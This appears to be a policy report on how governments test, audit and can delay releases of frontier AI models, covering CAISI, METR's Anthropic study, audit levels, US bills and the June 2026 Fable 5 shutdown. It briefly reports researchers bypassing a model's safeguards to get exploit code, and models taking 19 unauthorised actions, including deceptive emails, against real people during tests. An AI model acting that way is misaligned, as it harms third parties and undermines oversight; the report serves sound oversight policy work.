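Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to set up an AI security institute, and a small version was working by early August. It borrows capacity from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. Outside proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year.

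LawAI sees a problem with the temporary arrangement because both agencies lending capacity also enforce laws. A developer might confidentially share a weakness and then find that the network agency had asked the European Commission to investigate. LawAI recommends that the institute give regulators only general findings that don't identify a developer.

Pay is another difficulty. German law generally stops bodies that depend on federal money from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn, while industry pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45% since 2023. LawAI suggests setting up the institute as a federally owned company, as Germany did with its innovation agency, SPRIND. The government would still appoint the director and could give instructions. For this to work, parliament would also have to exempt the institute from the pay rule and let it carry money over from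 one year to the next.

### What testers are allowed to see

Skilled staff can learn only what they can find in a developer's models and records. Each step down the table requires the developer to disclose more confidential information.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| **Public model** | What an ordinary customer can do with it | Stronger models that the company uses in-house |
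| **Early model** | Problems that the developer can fix before release | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| **Model with safeguards removed** | Its full abilities, if the tests are good enough | How the company built it and what is coming next |
| **Internal records** | How fast the company's models are improving, and why | Whatever the company leaves out |
| **Evaluators inside the company** | How staff make decisions day to day | Matters that staff keep from them |

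CAISI has agreements with five developers that cover the first three kinds of access. It announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) says that CAISI can test models before and after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

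Removing a model's safeguards matters because testers learn very little about its abilities when it refuses a request. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be unable to do so, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer.

Some tests also have to take place in secret, since a good question about nuclear weapons may itself reveal classified information. For these, CAISI can draw on the TRAINS taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from November 2024, including the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. CAISI can afford only a few dozen staff, but with these agencies' help it can run nuclear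 or biological tests without hiring its own weapons scientists.

### Inside Anthropic's records

When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it had deeper access than CAISI's agreements describe. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it examined internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

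Nobody could have shown from public models alone that the speed of progress at Anthropic had doubled, because three of the models METR considered, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, had not been released. The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. A government that relied on public models might therefore have missed the doubling at a leading developer.

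Internal records still need careful reading. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from interviews and informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The 12-fold figure deserves similar caution, whereas the 1.9-fold estimate is based on test scores.

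Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic cut anything that wasn't already public, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable for both safety and national advantage, since a faster race is more dangerous and foreign rivals would read the details too. It is also a good argument for a public testing body, because officials bound by secrecy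 could read the full evidence and brief ministers even if most of it had to be left out of the public version.

Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from that promise, so the study isn't evidence of how well the arrangement works. Evaluators on site could watch staff make decisions, without waiting for the company to choose which records to hand over. But they might grow too close to the people they work beside. A government could reduce that risk by moving them between companies every year or so.

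### Access that a developer can take back

A developer can end voluntary access whenever it wants. Any company taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Companies could also remove private information about themselves, and METR noted these cuts only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions about risk.

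METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with developers, however honest its staff are. CAISI has a similar reason because it can't compel companies to show it anything.

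A legal right of access would prevent a company from withdrawing its cooperation entirely, though a developer that feared a fine might hand over only what the law required. Governments could combine mandatory and voluntary access. The law could guarantee early access to each frontier model and to a short list of records, such as the developer's own safety test results, and leave anything further voluntary. The testing body would then keep its guaranteed access even after a dispute with a developer, and developers would still have a reason to talk to it informally.

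### Hiring people from the companies they test

Many of the people who can test a frontier model well have worked for a company that builds one. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty". Short postings make recruitment easier, but they also mean that a tester may soon be looking for a job at a company whose model they are testing.

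Refusing to hire from developers would exclude much of the available talent, and the White House's removal of Collin Burns as CAISI's director shows how quickly a centre can lose its leader over a past employer. A centre would do better to make staff sell their shares in developers, keep them off tests of a former employer's models for a year or two, and require a waiting period before they join a company they have tested. These rules are easier to apply in a large team. If a centre has three biologists and two of them came from the same developer, only one can test that developer's next model.

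Contractors can have conflicts of interest too. Scale builds tests for CAISI and would like to build many more. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025. CAISI chose the subject of the first test (chemistry), which is a useful safeguard. It should also check the questions and run the test itself before relying on a contractor's scores.

### Findings that don't reach the people who need them

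Secrecy can keep good tests from being useful, and it can leave even officials without access, as when CISA went weeks without access to Claude Mythos. In November 2026, the White House cyber director's office refused to release key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI, although it had agreed in September to settle a lawsuit over them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping an attack method secret protects the public, but it is much harder to see how keeping the testing procedure secret does.

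A testing body can write up the same finding differently for different readers. If a model can break into a common type of hospital software, the software's maker needs the technical details at once. Hospitals need to know which systems to disconnect or update, and the public can learn how serious the problem was once it is fixed. A centre that spends nearly all its money on tests may discover a danger in time but have no staff free to warn the hospitals. IFP's equipped centre would spend $10.2 million a year, about 12% of its budget, on sharing findings, working with industry and shaping international standards.

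## Choosing how AI developers are checked

An AI model can pass every test at a centre like CAISI while its developer guards the weights badly or ignores its own rules about when to hold back a release. Somebody therefore has to check the developers as well as their models. Whoever designs this system has to decide what the rules apply to, who checks the developers, what standard the checkers use and who pays them.

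### Regulating the model, the use or the company

A law can cover AI models above a certain size, particular uses of AI such as hiring, or the companies that build the most powerful models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for covering the companies.

Their main example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working longer on each question. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at maths and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Regulators would also have had to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data. A law could instead cover any model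 that shows dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based law is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or another important service. They think an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advert. A narrower definition of the covered systems would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help with dangers that arise during training, such as a model learning to deceive, because the businesses that use the model can't detect them.

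Their sample wording for a company-based law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow company spending more easily than training methods, and small firms stay outside the law. The rules can also cover things that no test of a model would reveal, such as how a company protects its research secrets, screens staff who might sabotage its systems, and uses new models in-house. The law doesn't need to define a "new model", because the company reports at regular intervals and before any major decision.

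Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn that an auditor may correctly find a company's main chatbot safe but miss a riskier in-house version, or approve settings that the company changes a week later. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so it isn't independent support, but the examples are convincing on their own.

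A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Banking and labour law already deal with this kind of avoidance by treating companies under common control as one, and few firms could plausibly hide that they were building frontier models.

A harder objection to answer is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend less. A $1 billion threshold would miss a company that spent $300 million on a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they recommend huge investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also cautiously accept that a law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability. Combining the two triggers seems sensible. The spending threshold would decide who gets routine checks, and the second would catch a cheap but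 dangerous model once somebody had found the danger.

### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

The lightest form of checking relies on a safety framework, in which a developer publishes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 1, 2026, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that developers must also publish transparency reports and send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of serious safety incidents.

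These laws barely slow developers down, because nobody has to approve a framework before a release. They also give employees, journalists and rival companies a written promise to compare with what the developer does. California protects whistleblowers who report violations, but New York's law doesn't.

The main weakness is that each developer chooses its own standard and supplies most of the evidence of compliance. The penalties are also small. A first violation costs up to $1 million in either state, and a repeat violation in New York costs up to $3 million. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, $1 million is 0.02% of that revenue. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% would be $150 million.

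### Outside audits

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed by Governor JB Pritzker on July 6, 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer followed its framework, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. An annual audit can run alongside development, so it takes up staff time but needn't delay a release.

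The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper found no provision that gives officials an explicit right to the full version, although the developer must keep a copy. Officials who suspect that a developer has cut something embarrassing may therefore have trouble checking. A better law would let a few officials with security clearance read the whole report.

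Audits also depend on good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues from experience with financial audits that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made when decisions are taken. For example, an auditor who arrives in March can't easily tell why managers approved a release the previous June unless somebody wrote down the reasons then.

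### Government inspectors

A government can also send its own inspectors. Nuclear regulation is the most intensive version of this, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and strict rules for staff. Government inspectors lose nothing by reporting a problem, and a developer can show them secrets that it would keep out of a private auditor's published report.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues for private auditors because they can pay more than the civil service, buy computing power quickly and experiment with new methods, such as continuous audits run partly by AI. He adds that foreign governments might trust them more than an agency tied to the current American administration. Congress could fix the problems with pay and purchasing, and the House bill on CAISI would partly do so by allowing higher salaries for some experts. Britain's AI Security Institute also shows that a public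 body can find weaknesses in frontier models. Ball's point about foreign trust is more persuasive, though a private auditor with an American licence would still depend on the American government.

Inspectors also need a standard to apply. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes China's very exact standard for generative AI. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Companies know exactly what they have to do, but a fixed test covers only the dangers its writers thought of, which is a serious limitation for emerging risks.

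### Liability and insurance

Courts can check developers after harm occurs by making them pay for it. This requires no inspectors and doesn't delay release. It also suits risks that nobody has listed, because a victim can sue over a kind of accident that no rule mentions.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion causes $200 billion of damage, its victims recover at most a tenth of their losses. The other $180 billion costs the developer's owners nothing, so the developer has too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

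Insurance could help, since insurers that may have to pay claims have good reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But they have little past data for pricing new risks, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly, and to buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

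Ball suggests that a developer with a certificate from an approved auditor could receive some protection from lawsuits. This would encourage developers to accept audits, but it would also make the quality of those audits much more important, because if a careless auditor approved a dangerous system, the public would lose both the safety check and the right to compensation.

### How a regulatory market works

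Hadfield and Clark propose private regulators with much more power than an ordinary auditor. They argue that governments lack the skill to turn broad goals into technical rules, and that industry bodies with that skill shouldn't make value judgements for the public. In a regulatory market, the government chooses the goals and private firms compete to find ways to meet them. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

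They describe how this could reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government announces when it will start licensing private regulators and when developers must have a contract with one.
2. It sets an outcome. For instance, there must be high confidence that even skilled attackers can't get a model to help terrorists make dangerous toxins.
3. A panel of experts examines the firms that apply and licenses those whose methods are good enough.
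4. Each developer chooses a licensed firm, pays it and submits to its oversight. The developer can later switch to another.
5. The private regulator designs its own tests, demands changes and, if its contract and the government allow, imposes fines.
6. The government audits the results. It can suspend or withdraw the licence of a firm that does poor work.

Private regulators would compete on price and convenience, while government licensing would keep them all equally strict. The government would have to supervise only five or ten regulators, even in an industry with a thousand companies. These regulators could also work across borders. For example, one might check facial recognition systems by auditing the training data, and another by running statistical tests on the results. Each country could license the regulators whose methods it trusts, and an exporter could pick one that most of its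 markets accept. This would save the exporter money without requiring countries to agree on a single set of rules, so it could also serve national advantage.

The system relies on the government being able to measure outcomes. It can count car crashes, but AI catastrophes should be very rare. If a lax regulator's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be an even chance that none happened for 69 years. Officials would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods rather than wait for a track record. CAISI could help by attacking a random sample of the models that private regulators had approved.

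Competition between private regulators may also be weak because there are so few developers to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. If six developers divided their business equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark recognise that a market with very few developers could not support real competition, and they suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. But easier switching would help developers pressure a strict regulator by threatening to leave.

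Demand is also uncertain. Ball expects few large corporations to buy AI from a developer without a certificate. But Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that speakers at a February 2026 workshop said industry demand for independent checks was still too weak and investors were hesitant. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers, so it had no obvious reason to understate demand. For now, the law would probably have to create most of the market.

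### When the developer pays its checker

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked a rating could go to another agency, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Hadfield and Clark instead emphasize that the agencies were shielded from liability for mistakes and that no government body formally supervised them. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, where the aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the work it had left to Boeing.

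Financial auditing has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In response, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, though companies still pay their own auditors.

Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Auditors working under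 these rules reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI companies are much harder to assess than factory emissions, but auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check have the same conflict of interest.

A government could copy this by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Developers would lose the power to choose a lenient auditor, though the government would gain some power to choose a friendly one, so random assignment from a list of qualified firms would be safer. Brundage and colleagues also recommend these safeguards:

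- auditors disclose their financial ties to developers
- standard contracts stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor
- people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction
- a separate body, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation
- auditors assume the worst when a developer refuses access without a good reason

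### How deep an audit goes

The word "audit" can describe anything from three weeks of tests to years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they may miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
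| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents, and systems nobody mentioned | Already |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months, $1 million or more | Safety records, samples of test logs, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
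| **AAL-3, high** | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of cheating that nobody yet knows about | Perhaps late 2027 |

The recommended level is AAL-1 for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

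Cost is a weak argument against deeper audits of the largest companies. For a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, a $1 million audit is 0.03% of average annual spending, and a $5 million audit is 0.15%. The shortage of skilled auditors is a bigger obstacle. Suppose three firms can each run two four-month audits at a time. They can complete 18 audits a year, enough to audit ten companies annually. If the law required an audit before every major release, and each company made four major releases a year, the firms would need to complete 40. The opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, warns that such a shortage could work like a ban on new competitors. The shortage is another reason to audit companies on a schedule instead of auditing models one by one.

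Audit results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They call for yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, extra reviews after major releases, and automatic monitoring of live systems.

### American laws and proposals in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. That version would have required yearly audits of large developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to hire independent verifiers, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. According to amuse on X, the verifier would judge whether the developer's framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. That would go further than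 Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its framework.

Fathom supported the July bill but wanted the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe was imminent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verifiers, but MONITOR also requires official approval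 before a release, as the administration has in effect done since June. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

SAFE is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audits.

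The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives December 31 as the deadline for the auditors and January 31, 2027, as the date for minimum standards on internal controls. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard.

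President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Schiff replied that the profit motive and global competition make such promises unreliable, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. Formal models of AI races support Schiff's view, but the Accord has the advantage of speed. It gives developers about three months after signing to hire auditors, while Illinois gives them almost 18 months.

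| Arrangement | Who checks | Standard | Penalty | Argument about competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California and New York laws** | State officials, using developers' reports | Developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Similar state laws keep down the cost of complying |
| **Illinois law** | Auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 | Developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Same as above |
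| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standard | Government can block a dangerous model | Clear rules for a few large firms help America stay ahead |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verifiers, with official approval | Evaluations set up by a new regulator | No release without approval | Common rules protect careful firms from careless rivals |
| **SAFE AI Act draft** | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | Blocked release, and liability for harm to third parties | Domestic firms can slow down together, but foreign rivals may catch up |
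| **White House Accord** | Auditors hired by the companies | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | None in law | Voluntary promises avoid rules that could slow American firms |

The arguments in the last column are predictions, and nobody has measured the effects. One of them is much weaker now that Trahan has revised FRONTIER. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the June draft that preceded the bill, as saying that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make America fall behind China. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, so it would do less to prevent a patchwork. However, the three existing state laws are very similar, and DLA Piper thinks they may be becoming a national standard in practice.

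Other states are taking smaller steps. Virginia has told officials to study whether independent verifiers would work, and Connecticut has chosen to run a pilot. Connecticut has also passed rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to a legal overview by Tam in *United States*.

Like the bills on CAISI, these federal proposals will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a Republican president. In the meantime, the Accord could serve as a trial. If its auditors publish how much access they received and what they found, legislators will have a year of evidence before the first Illinois audits begin.

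## Designing the power to delay or stop a release

An auditor can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer can still release it unless someone has the power to stop the release. Licensing prohibits an activity unless officials permit it. Pre-release review is milder, since officials examine a model before release but can't necessarily block it. In June 2026, the Trump administration announced a voluntary review, and within weeks the administration was in practice deciding which models American companies could release.

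### From voluntary review to official approval

The White House began to consider a formal role in vetting new models in the spring of 2026, after Claude Mythos showed how well AI could hack. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump rejected an early draft that allowed 90 days for the review because he feared it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

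Trump signed the final version on June 2. The review in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) works like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead work on a classified test of how well models can hack, and on the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and the NSA's director decides.
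3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorising a compulsory licence. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access.

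On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

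The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

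Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The German broadcaster DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

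OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this shouldn't "become the long-term default". According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, the administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

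Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Most of what is known comes from leaks to Axios. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open models. During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. The framework was still secret in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

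### The administration's case and its critics

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the order's aims as stronger cyber defences, safer critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Anonymous officials gave more specific reasons for the June shutdown. One said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Another said export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

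A short hold while defenders repair their systems is easy to justify in principle, but it's much less clear that the government's hold was of this kind. Lutnick lifted the controls in return for promises from Anthropic, which doesn't show whether the government had finished strengthening its defences.

Critics on the left and right mostly object to any president holding this power alone. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. But it warns that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the Democrats.

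On the libertarian side, Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, opposes approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. But Londoño thinks the current system may be worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds within a process that Congress established. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

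The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable, and seems right to credit the order with building a government test for dangerous abilities, which any workable compulsory system would need.

### Faults in the design

The most basic fault, which Ball criticised in Hyperdimensional, is the lack of a known standard for approval. The administration has a good reason to hide its test questions, since models can learn them, but that reason does not apply to the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observes that the government has for decades published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI rule could similarly require review once a model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

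The NSA's director also has too many roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models and government agencies make the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds their work. They would therefore be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

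Responsibility for overseeing the test is too scattered. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, calls it a "three-headed hydra" because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the lead. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days, or still disagree with the developer. Formally, the developer can then go ahead with the release, though few would risk it after June.

Nobody has defined a "trusted partner". A bank that qualifies gets extra weeks to find and repair security flaws in its software, while a rival that doesn't qualify is exposed for longer. Just Security notes that one law firm quickly advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running part of the power grid, rather than on its connections to the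 White House.

Vague rules also make favouritism and retaliation hard to detect. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon when Commerce acted, and many people suspected a connection, which allies of the administration denied. OpenAI also had to delay, even though it had signed a Pentagon contract, which is weak evidence against pure retaliation. However, OpenAI received a request before launch and waited 13 days, whereas Anthropic received an order after launch and lost 19 days. Amazon's report or a grudge could explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell which without a written public reason.

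The legal basis is weak too. The June order cites no statute authorizing the president to require permission for a release, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose that requirement without one. Commerce used export controls instead. According to the Atlantic Council, these normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to taking a whole service offline. The legal doubt is bad for safety as well as for companies, because if a developer challenged the power in court and won, the government might have no way to act in a real emergency.

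Finally, the order's test covers only hacking skill, so it wouldn't catch a model whose main danger was helping someone make a pathogen. It could also miss new kinds of behaviour. Nolan reports that in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, including deceptive emails, by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. A hacking score is little help in predicting whether a model will attack the wrong target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that there will be gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

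### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold pays if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the delay. The chance of harm at which the two are equal is:

break-even chance = (cost per week × number of weeks) ÷ (size of the harm × share of such harms that review averts)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a four-week hold on a release costs $200 million a week, or $800 million in total. The feared disaster would do $50 billion of damage, and review would prevent half of such disasters, so review is worth an average of $25 billion when the disaster would otherwise happen. The hold is therefore worth its cost if the model would have more than a 3.2% chance of causing the disaster without review, since $800 million is 3.2% of $25 billion.

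| Change to the illustration | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.2% |
| Hold lasts 1 week | 0.8% |
| Hold lasts 12 weeks | 9.6% |
| Delay costs $400 million a week | 6.4% |
| Disaster would cost $5 billion | 32% |
| Disaster would cost $500 billion | 0.32% |
| Review averts 90% of such disasters | 1.8% |
| Review averts 10% | 16% |
| Review averts 1% | 160%, so the hold never pays |

The last row is roughly Anthropic's side of the Fable dispute. If other models on the market could already do what Amazon's technique unlocked, switching off Fable prevented almost nothing. The government's position was that a few weeks would let it strengthen its networks, which would raise the share of disasters averted. The two sides could have disagreed about the hold even if they agreed about how dangerous AI hacking was.

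The calculation is also a strong argument against holding every release. If five developers each made four major releases a year, holding all 20 for four weeks each would cost $16 billion a year. The holds would break even only if releases without review would cause a $50 billion disaster about every 19 months. Reviewing all 20 could still make sense, because a review that ran alongside the developer's own tests would not delay the release.

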